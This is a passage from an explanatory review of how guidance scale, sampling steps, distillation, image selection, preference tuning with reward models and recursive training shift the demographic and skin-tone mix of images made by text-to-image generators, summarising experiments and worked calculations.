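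Their remedy, StayFair, builds on this alteration by choosing a different shift of the empty prompt for each occupation. On FLUX.2 it reduced the average variation across scales from 15.9 to 8.4 points with little change in measured image quality. Other researchers had fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for gender balance at a scale of 7.5, but the share of women still varied by 19.3 points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. A model that seems balanced at its default setting can therefore become unbalanced when a user changes the scale. StayFair reduced the fine-tuned model's variation to 9.4 points.

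Kim and colleagues also examined race on Stable Diffusion 3, labeling people as White, Black, Asian or Indian. They measured change by total variation, the fraction of images that would have to move to another group for two sets to match. Between the two most different scales for each occupation, total variation averaged 20.2%, which again includes some chance variation. In images of authors, the majority group grew at the expense of a minority. The reverse happened for singers and scientists, and the share of White singers fell. As in the doctor and athlete example, the group that shrank was not always the smallest.

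Guidance does not always produce a strong skew. Rahman and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight guidance scales from 2 to 20 and scored how masculine each image looked from 0 to 1. The average score stayed high for a lawyer, low for a librarian and near 0.5 for a scientist. Under the idealised formula, guidance keeps a prompt's images balanced if the model's images without a prompt are also balanced, so the result for scientists may be consistent with it.

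These experiments show that guidance can change which people appear, and given the results for race, it probably affects skin tone too. But none of them measured skin tone as a colour, so they don't show how often guidance makes darker skin rarer, or whether it narrows the range of tones within a group.

### The denoiser's best guess

Um and colleagues make a different argument, which applies even without a prompt. At each step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise:

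x̂₀ = [x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε(x_t)] / √α_t.

For a perfectly trained network, this estimate is the weighted average described earlier, which leans towards common images.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose 90% of faces have an L* of 70 and 10% have an L* of 40. The program adds random noise to L*, and the noise happens to be zero in each case below. The network isn't given the noise value, so its output must still account for both kinds of face.

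| Standard deviation of the noise | Best guess for a face at 40 | Best guess for a face at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| 10 | 42.7 | 70.0 |

With strong noise, an observed value of 40 more likely came from a light face with negative noise than from a dark face, because light faces are nine times as common. The network's estimate is therefore 25 points too light for the dark face, but only 2 points too dark for the light one. With weaker noise, both estimates are close to the true values. In a real photograph, many pixels carry information about skin tone, so the noise would have to be much stronger to hide the skin tone.

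Um and colleagues turn this error into a measure of how unusual an image is, which they call the minority score:

minority score = average of d(x₀, x̂₀) over random draws of noise,

where d is a measure of the difference between the original image and the estimate. If d is the squared difference, the score equals the squared error of the noise prediction multiplied by (1 − α_t)/α_t. For the single draw in the first row of the table, the squared differences are about 640 for the dark face and 4 for the light one. The score needs no labels, and a single draw of noise per image worked well in practice.

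An image can have a high score even when the network has learned it well. The network in the two-face example is perfect, and its error on the dark face is large only because the noisy input is ambiguous.

Even so, a perfect sampler reproduces the shares in the data, as the two-face case shows. At the start, when there is only noise, the best guess for every image is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67, a tone that no face in the data has. If the sampler jumped there in one step, it would produce 67 every time. Instead, it makes a small move, computes a new estimate and repeats. Starting points that lead slightly towards 40 get darker estimates in later steps, and the rest get lighter ones. In this one-dimensional case, an exact sampler that adds no fresh noise keeps the starting points in order, so exactly the lowest 10% end at 40 and the rest end at 70, which matches the data.

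Averaging alone therefore doesn't make dark skin rarer than it is in the data. Um and colleagues acknowledge this, but they object that faithful sampling makes rare images slow and expensive to collect. The face generators that Thong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested without prompts also roughly matched the shares in their training data. The denoiser's bias towards common images could still matter when a sampler takes too few steps to correct its early estimates.

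### Using fewer steps

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that using more steps made rare images rarer. If early averaging were the main problem, using fewer steps should have had that effect. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", varied the number of steps from 6 to 250, and had another model label the gender of each person. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%, although the network had not changed. An image quality score levelled off early, while the share of men continued to rise.

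Roos and colleagues hypothesize that rough early steps push some images towards rarer results, and that later steps repair the visible errors. Alternatively, a run with more steps may follow the guided distribution more accurately. If guidance had already made women rare in that distribution, the more accurate run would produce fewer of them.

Smaller models trained on portraits and on digits with coloured backgrounds showed similar patterns. A low guidance scale combined with few steps produced unusual combinations more often than they appeared in the training data, and a high scale produced them less often. Adding more fresh noise during generation made the common combinations more frequent, contrary to what the researchers first expected. This happened only in the middle part of the run, when the background colour was being determined. These results show that more randomness does not always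 mean more variety. They also make it harder to tell what a model has learned, because the same network can exaggerate or reduce an imbalance depending on how it is run.

### Distilled models

Many fast image generators are distilled models, in which a developer trains a "student" network to produce in one to four steps what a slower "teacher" produces in about 30. Some methods train the student to reach the teacher's result from any point in the process. Others use a discriminator, as a GAN does, or try to match the overall distribution of the teacher's images. A student can lose variety because its teacher's images were already made with a high guidance scale, or because its own training favours common results.

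In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower models they are meant to replace. The prompts named 48 kinds of object, such as a car or a scarf, without giving a colour. For each prompt, they generated 64 images with each model and had a vision-language model label the colours. They used total variation to measure how far each fast model's colour distribution shifted from the slower model's, then subtracted the difference that two batches from the slower model would show by chance.

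The shifts ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. SDXL Turbo, a four-step replacement for SDXL, had a shift of 0.254, so about a quarter of its images would have to change colour to match SDXL's mix of colours. Turbo and another fast model, DMD2, drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a fast version of FLUX did the reverse.

The changes in DMD2 closely resembled those from raising SDXL's guidance scale from 5 to about 15, which supports the idea that distillation can build strong guidance into a model. Turbo followed a different pattern, in which the most common colour for a prompt became about 19 percentage points more common. In a separate set of prompts, Turbo's average shift was 0.093, but only 0.026 for prompts where the variety of labels had not fallen. Much of the shift was therefore a loss of variety, though some prompts changed their usual colour without becoming less varied.

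The study also contains a direct test of skin tone, based on 32 occupation prompts with 64 images each.

| Fast version of SDXL | Shift in object colour | Shift in perceived skin tone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 0.254 | 0.111 (0.072 to 0.152) |
| LCM | 0.054 | 0.038 (0.008 to 0.069) |
| Lightning | 0.060 | 0.016 (−0.008 to 0.040) |

Only Turbo's shift is clear. The interval for LCM excludes zero, but in simulations with no real difference, intervals for this measure excluded zero 56% of the time. Yin and colleagues give the size of the skin-tone shifts but not their direction, so Turbo may have drawn lighter skin, darker skin or a narrower range of tones. The result shows that distillation can change skin tones and that the method of distillation matters, but it isn't evidence that fast models generally remove dark skin.

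Distillation is a form of training, so images that a fast, distilled model rarely produces could be missing from its network altogether. This was mostly not true of object colours. When the prompt named a colour, the shift fell by 74 to 90% in the five models tested, which suggests that the fast models could still produce the colours they usually left out. Starting each image with the slow model and finishing it with the fast one also reduced the shift, from 0.297 to 0.160 for Turbo and from 0.201 to 0.141 for DMD2. The early steps therefore seem to determine much of an image's colour, as expected if they resolve the largest ambiguities.

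### Choosing the best of several images

Many users generate several images and keep one. Software can do the same by ranking the images by a score, such as a CLIP score for how well each image matches the prompt. Astolfi and colleagues treated this filtering as a setting comparable to the guidance scale. They found that filtering and raising the guidance scale both make images more realistic and closer to the prompt, but less varied.

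If dark-skinned and light-skinned people receive the same distribution of scores, choosing the highest-scoring image from each batch leaves their shares unchanged on average. If one group tends to score slightly lower, its share falls, and it falls further as the batch grows. In Maluleke and colleagues' test with real photographs, workers preferred the white person's picture in 55.2% of pairs. Suppose a selector has that preference, the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and 10% of the generated images show dark-skinned people. Their share of the chosen images would be 9.1% when choosing the best of two, 8.4% for the best of four and about 7.4% for the best of 16.

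This loss is modest compared with the loss that strong guidance can cause in the idealised formula. A score for matching the prompt could have a larger effect, because it favours the same typical images as guidance. If the best-scoring pictures of doctors mostly showed light-skinned men in white coats, such a picture would be more likely to be selected from a large batch.

Selection can also restore variety if the aim is a balanced set instead of the best single image. Yin and colleagues generated 128 candidates for each object with a fast model, discarded poor ones, and chose 32 whose mix of colours most closely matched that of the slow model. According to human labels, this reduced the colour shift by 10% for Turbo, 12% for DMD2 and 35% for the fast version of FLUX, without a material loss of quality.

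They then used the images to train a program that recognises objects, and tested it on equal numbers of objects in six colours. The table shows its accuracy overall and on the colour it handled worst.

| Source of training images | Overall accuracy | Worst colour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow model | 78.4% | 70.1% |
| Fast model, random choice | 72.1% | 59.8% |
| Fast model, chosen for quality | 72.6% | 61.2% |
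| Fast model, chosen to match the slow model's colours | 76.4% | 67.3% |

Choosing images for quality alone did no visible harm here, but it recovered little of what the fast model had lost. Choosing images to match the slow model's colours recovered most of it. The same method could in principle preserve a mixture of skin tones, if the candidates include enough dark-skinned people and the slow model's own mixture is worth copying.

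## The case that optimising for human preference narrows skin tones

If a group's pictures score slightly lower, picking the highest-scoring image from each batch reduces that group's share only a little. Developers can go further and adjust the generator, or the noise it starts from, so that every image scores highly. The score usually comes from a reward model, which learns to prefer a narrow set of faces if people do. Optimisation could then make nearly every image follow what began as a slight preference. Dark-skinned people could disappear from the model's output even if it had learned to draw them well.

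### How reward models learn and where developers use them

Training typically starts with pairs of images made for the same prompt. People choose the one they prefer, and the network learns a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

fits their choices. A difference of 0.5 means that people choose the higher-scoring image about 62% of the time.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three widely used reward models. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous web app users, who entered prompts and clicked the image they liked better. For ImageReward, annotators rated each image for realism, harmlessness and how well it matched the prompt, then ranked the images overall. For HPS, annotators ranked images from ten generators, putting quality ahead of the match to the prompt. PickScore and HPS both started from CLIP.

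Developers use such scores at several stages. They can discard low-scoring pictures before training, as with the aesthetic filter for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They can also use the scores to fine-tune a finished generator so that its average score rises, choose among its outputs, or compare it with rival models. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 models on a public leaderboard for open-weight image generators in August 2026. Ten had gone through some form of preference tuning and three had not, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The documentation didn't show whether the other five had.

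### From a small preference to a large loss

Fine-tuning of this kind often has two aims, a high average score and an output that stays close to the original model's. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, the developer looks for the q that maximises

Σ q(x)·r(x) − β · Σ q(x)·ln[q(x)/p(x)].

The second sum measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, ln q(x) equals ln p(x) + r(x)/β plus a constant, so

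q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Suppose a group makes up 20% of a model's images, and its images score 0.5 lower than all others. With β = 0.25, optimisation multiplies the group's odds by exp(−0.5/0.25) = 0.135, which lowers them from 0.25 to 0.034 and its share to about 3%. The table gives results for other values of β and for a group that starts as the majority.

| β | Group that starts at 20% | Group that starts at 80% |
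|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The majority group loses ground too, because the score determines which group shrinks, not the group's size as with GAN truncation.

Even a weak preference can more than halve a group's share of images. The 55.2% preference for pictures of white people in Maluleke and colleagues' test corresponds to a score difference of 0.21. With that difference, fine-tuning with β = 0.25 would reduce a 10% share to 4.6%, a larger loss than choosing the best of 16 images would cause.

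A general preference for lighter skin lowers the share of dark skin without narrowing the range of tones, while a preference for one particular tone narrows the range. In an example with β = 0.25 again, skin lightness (L*) starts with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 12. If the score rises steadily with lightness, by 0.01 per point, the mean moves to 70.8 and the share of faces below 60 falls from 34% to 18%, but the standard deviation stays at 12. If the score instead peaks at 65 and is 0.25 lower for a face 12 points lighter or darker, the mean stays at 65, the standard deviation shrinks to 6.9, and the share of faces below 41 falls from 2.3% to 0.03%.

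Variety can also shrink even when all groups score equally on average. As β approaches zero, the model comes to produce only the highest-scoring images, which may resemble one another.

### Optimising the noise

Magid and colleagues tested how reward models affect the race of the people in an image. They optimised the starting noise and left the generators' weights unchanged, a technique from *ReNO* (2024) for models that draw an image in one step. Noise optimisation is slow with ordinary diffusion models. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) estimates that running an earlier version on one standard set of prompts takes about 775 GPU hours. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains an add-on that adjusts the noise, so users don't have to run a new search for every image.

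The search repeats one update:

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, prompt), prompt)].

G is the generator, R is the reward model, and η is the step size. K keeps the noise statistically ordinary, and the sign of λ determines whether the search raises or lowers the score.

The experiment had four stages.

1. The researchers combined 15 occupations, two genders and four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and Latino). For each of the 120 combinations, they made three reference pictures with prompts that named the race and gender.
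2. They searched for noise from which a one-step model would draw a similar person when the prompt named only the occupation, such as "doctor".
3. Starting from that noise, they ran 100 updates to raise the score.
4. They labelled the person's race before and after. CLIP compared each image with its averages for real people in the Chicago Face Database, grouped by the race and gender those people had reported, and the closest average supplied the label.

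They used three one-step generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α. The search in stage 2 was meant to produce equal numbers of images of each group but often failed, so 62% of the 1,800 starting images showed White people and 26% showed Black people.

With HPS, an average of 89.2% of the images of non-White people became images of White people, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. The researchers also included a control called Incompression, which scores only the amount of fine detail in an image and was not trained on images or preferences. It still turned 19.6% of the images of non-White people into images of White people, so some drift happens whichever score is used. Because images of White people can also become images of other groups, the table includes the resulting shares, calculated from the published counts.

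| Score | Non-White to White, average of three groups | White share afterwards (62% before) | Black share afterwards (26% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 95% | 3% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 90% | 4% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 67% | 22% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 54% | 35% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 19.9% | 44% | 34% |
| Incompression (control) | 19.6% | 61% | 24% |

The control left the racial mix almost unchanged, so the optimisation procedure probably doesn't explain the results with HPS and ImageReward. But the table doesn't support a general claim about human preference, because PickScore is also trained on people's choices and it increased the share of Black people.

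A weak effect on the images doesn't seem to explain PickScore's different result. In a separate test with full-body pictures, PickScore raised the share of images a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, more than any other score did.

The researchers also reversed the sign of λ, so that the search lowered the score. With HPS, the White share fell to 52% and the Black share rose to 30%, as one would expect if HPS scores White faces higher. With ImageReward, the White share was 63%, almost where it started.

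The design limits what the results imply for ordinary image generators. In a one-step model, a change in the noise can alter the whole person at once, and the search adjusts the noise for each image separately. The penalty K keeps each piece of noise typical but does not preserve the mixture of people across images, whereas β in fine-tuning keeps the whole distribution near the original. Images from searched noise may also change more easily than typical ones, although the control suggests this explains only part of the effect.

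The race labels come from CLIP, which is also one of the scores tested and the starting point for HPS and PickScore, so shared errors could distort the percentages. Magid and colleagues also tried classifying skin tone but stopped because the estimates were highly sensitive to lighting and shading. Their experiment is strong evidence that two popular reward models can change the apparent race of the people in an image. A large fall in the share of Black people very probably lowers the share of dark skin too, but the study did not measure the share or range of skin tones.

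### Do the scores themselves favour White faces?

To explain the shifts, Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differ mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even with prompts such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to assess whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked White people high for flattering prompts and low for unflattering ones. For prompts about occupations, the scores also tended to be higher for the gender that dominates the job in US labour statistics.

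The HPS and ImageReward rankings do not follow skin tone. In instrument readings from Lu, Xiao and colleagues, Chinese skin was on average almost as light as Caucasian skin, and African skin was about 20 L* points darker than Chinese skin. A score that penalised only dark skin should have ranked Black faces lowest.

Another test of HPS ranked the groups differently. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each of 294 prompts, which combined seven ethnic groups with 42 activities such as baking or fishing. They scored the pictures against prompts that said only "a person", then converted the scores into a share for each group, which would be 14.3% if a model had no preference. HPS version 2.0 gave White people the smallest share, 10.1%, and Middle Eastern people the largest. Version 2.1 gave Latino people the largest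 share and Black people the smallest. PickScore gave East Asian people the largest share and Indian people the smallest.

These preferences are small compared with the shifts in the noise experiment, and they contradict the finding that HPS consistently ranks images of White people highest. The two studies used different pictures, and possibly different versions of HPS. A score's racial preference may therefore depend heavily on the kind of image, so it is risky to predict what tuning will do from a single test of the score.

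Cai and colleagues also examined whether the preferences came from the human choices. White people appeared in 43% of the images that people preferred in the HPS dataset and 40% of those in PickScore's. These figures don't establish that people favoured White faces, because they also depend on how many of the images on offer showed White people.

### Fine-tuned image models

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined a generator whose weights do change. They use the term "preference mode collapse" for the loss of variety that comes from tuning a model towards a preference score. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and tonal qualities such as brightness.

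For faces, the benchmark uses features from a face-recognition network to compute average pairwise similarity, so a higher value means the faces look more alike. The tonal measure adds together the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast, so a higher value means more variety.

The researchers tuned FLUX.1-dev with three existing methods, using either HPS alone or HPS combined with a CLIP score.

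| Tuning method and score | HPS score | Face similarity | Style variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| SRPO, HPS | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
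| SRPO, HPS and CLIP | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.402 |

The two methods that raised the HPS score most used HPS alone, and both made faces much more alike. SRPO with HPS alone did not raise the score, and its faces became slightly more varied. This fits the theory that more variety is lost as the pressure to score highly grows. Adding CLIP, which rewards images that match the prompt, kept face similarity at or below its original level for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, though both still lost variety in style and tone.

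Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align, first learns a correction to how the reward model encodes the prompt, then tunes the generator with the corrected score. With HPS as the only reward, it raised the HPS score to 0.343 and lowered face similarity to 0.251, so the score can rise without a loss of variety. Shorter training could explain some of the advantage, since D²-Align tuned the generator for 20 steps and the two GRPO methods tuned it for 300.

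None of this measures skin tone. Every face prompt names one of six ethnicities, along with an age, a gender and a feature such as arched eyebrows. Faces could have become more alike because the tuned model ignored the ethnicity in the prompt, which would probably reduce the range of skin tones. They could also have become more alike because the model drew the right ethnicity with the same few features, which might not reduce that range.

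Lighting could also distort a comparison of L* before and after such tuning. Chen and colleagues report that tuned models often produce overexposed images, which would make skin look lighter and more uniform.

### Fine-tuned video models

Cai and colleagues traced the process from scores to finished output by tuning one video generator with three reward models. They made ten videos for each of 42 prompts about "a person", and three vision-language models labelled the ethnicity of the person shown. They report the results as deviations from equal shares. These deviations add up only if "equal" refers to the groups that appear in the videos, and the number of such groups changes with tuning, so the table converts the deviations back into ordinary shares.

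| | White | Middle Eastern | East Asian | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 89.0% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | none |
| HPS 2.0 | 86.7% | 13.3% | none | none | none |
| HPS 2.1 | 92.9% | 7.1% | none | none | none |
| PickScore | 88.3% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The model generated White people about nine times in ten before any tuning, so preference tuning cannot be the main cause of the skew. The changes after tuning were small and went in different directions. Black people disappeared after both kinds of HPS tuning, but they had appeared in only five of 420 videos before. The ethnicity labels add uncertainty because their correlation with human judgments was 0.73.

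The scores predicted some of the changes. HPS 2.0 had scored Middle Eastern people highest, and their share rose. HPS 2.1 had scored Latino people highest, yet none appeared after tuning. The formula for the optimum may explain this. If p(x) is close to zero, a moderately higher score still leaves the tuned model's probability close to zero, so preference tuning can remove a rare group far more easily than it can restore one.

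Another experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence of cause and effect, though for gender rather than skin tone. Cai and colleagues trained two reward models on the same pairs of images and changed only the preference labels, which always favoured the man for the first model and the woman for the second. Before tuning, men made up about 90% of the people in videos generated from prompts that named an ethnicity. Tuning with the first reward model raised this to 98%, and tuning with the second lowered it to 65%. Preference data that consistently favoured lighter or darker skin could plausibly have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested this.

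### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues propose that the main preference involved is for attractive people. They asked 47 participants to rank faces in sets of four, telling them that the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive. This happened even when the researchers asked about image quality, though the effect was stronger when they asked about aesthetic preference.

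The researchers then edited 100 celebrity portraits one attribute at a time, using the 40 attributes labelled in the CelebA collection, and correlated the strength of each edit with seven scores. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation with four of the five human preference models they tested, with values from 0.49 to 0.68. For the fifth, ImageReward, the strongest correlation was with "narrow eyes", at −0.39.

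Pale skin is one of the 40 attributes but is not among the five strongest correlates of any score. This counts against the idea that reward models mainly respond to light skin, but it doesn't show that they ignore it. For PickScore, the fifth-strongest correlation was 0.51, so pale skin could have correlated substantially and still missed the list. Edits that make a face more "attractive" may also change its skin, because the editing tool can alter related features, and the "attractive" attribute reflects the tastes of the people who labelled the photographs.

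Two further tests looked at race in generated faces. In the first, Mannering and colleagues optimised the noise of PixArt-α with HPS 2.1 for 300 images, using prompts for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Their classifier labelled every face White both before and after, so the test could not show a loss of non-White faces. In the second, they used PickScore to change the weights of a generator trained on celebrity portraits. They compared 1,000 images made from the same random seeds before and after the change, and found that non-White faces commonly became White.

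The second result adds evidence from retrained weights to the evidence from optimised noise, but it conflicts with Magid and colleagues' finding that PickScore reduced the White share. The conflict may arise because most faces in CelebA are White, so tuning that makes faces more typical would also tend to make them White, whichever race PickScore scores highest. Mannering and colleagues conclude that preference tuning shifts output towards "younger, female, and lighter-skinned faces", although their classifier recorded age, gender and race, not skin colour.

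They also show that developers can remove much of an unwanted preference from a score without retraining the reward model. They add a correction proportional to the predicted attractiveness A,

corrected score = S + b₀A + b₁,

and choose b₀ and b₁ so that the new score reveals as little as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. For HPS version 3 on faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The same correction could use skin tone in place of attractiveness, provided that developers had a measure of skin tone that didn't change with the lighting.

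## Does training on generated images remove minority groups in practice?

Scarce data, sampling settings and preference tuning can all make a single model produce fewer images of rare groups. Recursive training is predicted to cause a loss that grows with each round. Researchers who doubt this prediction mostly accept that a model degrades if it learns only from its predecessor's output. They dispute that developers train models this way, and they point out that "collapse" often refers to something much less serious than the disappearance of a group.

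### What the sceptics dispute

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and they show how two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained face generators on real portraits plus a growing pool of generated ones. The error, measured by FID, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues counted it as collapse only if the error kept growing without limit, so they took the plateau as evidence against it (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024).

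The main objection is that many of the most alarming experiments discard all earlier images in each round. Schaeffer and colleagues call this unrealistic because earlier data remains on the internet after a model is trained. They expect filters to improve and datasets to keep growing, with generated material accumulating beside the real material.

They forecast that average error will not grow without limit, but that some rare outputs will disappear at an unknown rate, often disadvantaging particular subgroups. To their knowledge, nobody had worked out how accumulating data affects any kind of collapse other than rising average error.

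### Adding generated images to real ones

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive models on generated data, either replacing the previous training data with each model's output or adding the output to everything collected so far. With language models and a diffusion model of molecules, error rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation.

They also proved a limit for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Under replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in round i. Its random error therefore shifts the model only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total can never exceed

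1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first round. The old data are essential to this result. If the latest model generates the whole enlarged dataset afresh each time, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

A limit on average error doesn't by itself protect a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the data and everyone else's error stays the same, the group's error could rise 65-fold before the average reached 1.64 times its starting value.

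By the same reasoning, accumulation protects a group's share well against chance, but less well against a consistent bias. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 photographs with 50 dark-skinned people in hats, the group's share of the growing pool would typically drift through chance alone by less than 0.06 percentage points from its initial 0.5%, however many rounds followed. For a consistent bias, the table assumes, as before, that an image of a dark-skinned person is only 80% as likely to survive selection as any other, and that each round adds 10,000 generated images.

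| Round | Share if new images replace old ones | Share if images accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 0.13% | 6.0% |

Accumulation reduces a near-total loss to a moderate one. The share would keep falling, but it would take more than 700 rounds to halve again. Keeping the old photographs therefore protects the group well over any realistic number of rounds, provided the bias is no stronger than this.

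Developers may not train on all the data they keep. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) let data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size subset, and performance declined slowly. Adding new photographs may not prevent all drift either. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses training loops that add new real data every round and finds that one of four sources of error is enough to move the model steadily away from the original distribution.

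Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on the face dataset CelebA. Under replacement, the output shrank to a single kind of face. Under accumulation, average error rose much more slowly and the faces still varied by gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. This impression comes from sample images rather than a count, and autoencoders tend to blur small details anyway. Still, it fits the concern that common features can survive while rarer ones disappear.

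### Experiments that count groups

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) for the claim that marginalised communities disappear along with the tail of the distribution. *Fairness Feedback Loops* tracked groups through repeated training on images.

Wyllie and colleagues trained each generator on images from the previous one, then used a classifier to sort 1,000 of each generator's images into groups. The table shows the results for training on generated images alone.

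| Dataset | Rounds | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST (tinted handwritten digits) | 40 | Two colours | Images converge on a shape like an 8; colour balance changes little |
| ColoredSVHN (tinted house numbers) | 40 | Two colours | Images converge on a shape like a 3; digits below 5 in the majority colour come to dominate |
| CelebA | 5 to 10 | Gender | The minority group falls to 0% |
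| FairFace (faces balanced by race) | 5 to 10 | Race and age | Images deteriorate badly, but the groups keep their shares |

The most striking result, from CelebA, concerns gender rather than skin tone. Men make up about 42% of CelebA, so the group that disappeared was probably men. Chance can't plausibly remove such a large group within ten rounds. More likely, errors in the generators pulled all the images towards one kind of face. This can affect the count of each group. In the digit experiments, once all the images looked alike, the classifier put most of them in whichever category they resembled. Wyllie and colleagues describe the outcome as difficult to predict.

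FairFace is more relevant to race. The shares of racial groups stayed stable, but the first generator, trained on real photographs, already produced too few people from the six non-white groups. Much of the racial loss therefore came before any model was trained on generated images, although errors in the race classifier may have exaggerated it.

Adding real images until they made up half the training data greatly slowed the decline. Wyllie and colleagues also proposed a correction called STAR, which resamples the data in each training batch.

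1. The program draws a pool of 125 images.
2. Classifiers label each image by group and by class, such as attractive or not.
3. The program tries to fill an equal quota from each combination, for example 25 images from each of four.
4. If a combination runs short, the program fills the gap with random images from the rest of the pool.

Suppose one combination makes up 4% of the pool, or five images. The batch will include all five, which raises the combination's share to 5%. With a pool of this size, STAR can raise a rare combination's share by at most a quarter in each round. That would offset the 20% penalty assumed in the earlier table, but not a much larger one.

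Applying STAR to the generators better preserved the balance of groups and classes in all four datasets. It did not produce equal shares in CelebA, and in FairFace too few images of the smallest groups were available for it to use. Wyllie and colleagues warn that repeatedly selecting the same few images may also speed up the loss of variety within a group. They acknowledge that race labels may not represent the various skin tones within each group, so even a successful correction by race could leave a narrow range of skin tones.

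### Gradually replacing photographs

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, found no consistent rise in bias when generated images replaced real ones in training data. They used two captioned image collections, COCO and CC3M, the latter with about 2.8 million images still available. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new image for each original caption, then replaced a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original images, or all of them, and trained new models on each version.

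These new models were OpenCLIP, which matches images with text, and two programs that write captions. None of them generates images. The results for skin tone were mixed.

| Model and test | Change as generated images replaced real ones |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, finding CC3M pictures of lighter- and darker-skinned people | The gap in accuracy stayed constant |
| OpenCLIP, the same test on COCO | No clear trend |
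| ClipCap, bias in captions | Rose from 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Transformer captioner, bias in captions | 2.2 at both ends, with fluctuations between |

The caption score measures how much more easily a program can guess a person's skin tone from the model's captions than from human-written ones, after words that reveal it are masked. A higher score suggests that the model associates skin tone more strongly with settings or activities.

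Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of a consistent trend. The first is that the original collections were already skewed. Of the validation images labelled as showing lighter or darker skin, only 9% in CC3M and 10% in COCO show darker skin. If Stable Diffusion generates a similar mixture, replacing the photographs changes little. The second is that Stable Diffusion blurs many faces, which could prevent the new models from learning either good or bad associations with a group.

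The experiment shows that training once on many generated images doesn't necessarily worsen a model's treatment of darker-skinned people. Because it has only one round, and the original captions keep the subjects of the pictures fixed, it can't show whether a generator would draw darker-skinned people less often after several rounds.

### Distortion from a small share of generated faces

Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, retrained an image generator on data balanced by gender, age and race. They selected 900 portraits from FFHQ, 30 for each of 30 combinations of these traits, and used them as starting points to generate 900 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then retrained the model for five rounds on different mixtures of real and generated faces, with prompts such as "a photo of a young Indian woman".

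Every mixture that contained generated faces led to severe distortion by the fifth round, even at the lowest proportion of one generated face among the 30 in each demographic group (3.3%). Retraining on real faces alone didn't cause this distortion, so the retraining procedure can't be the whole explanation. Matching the generated images' colours to those of real photographs didn't help, and neither did replacing the worst images.

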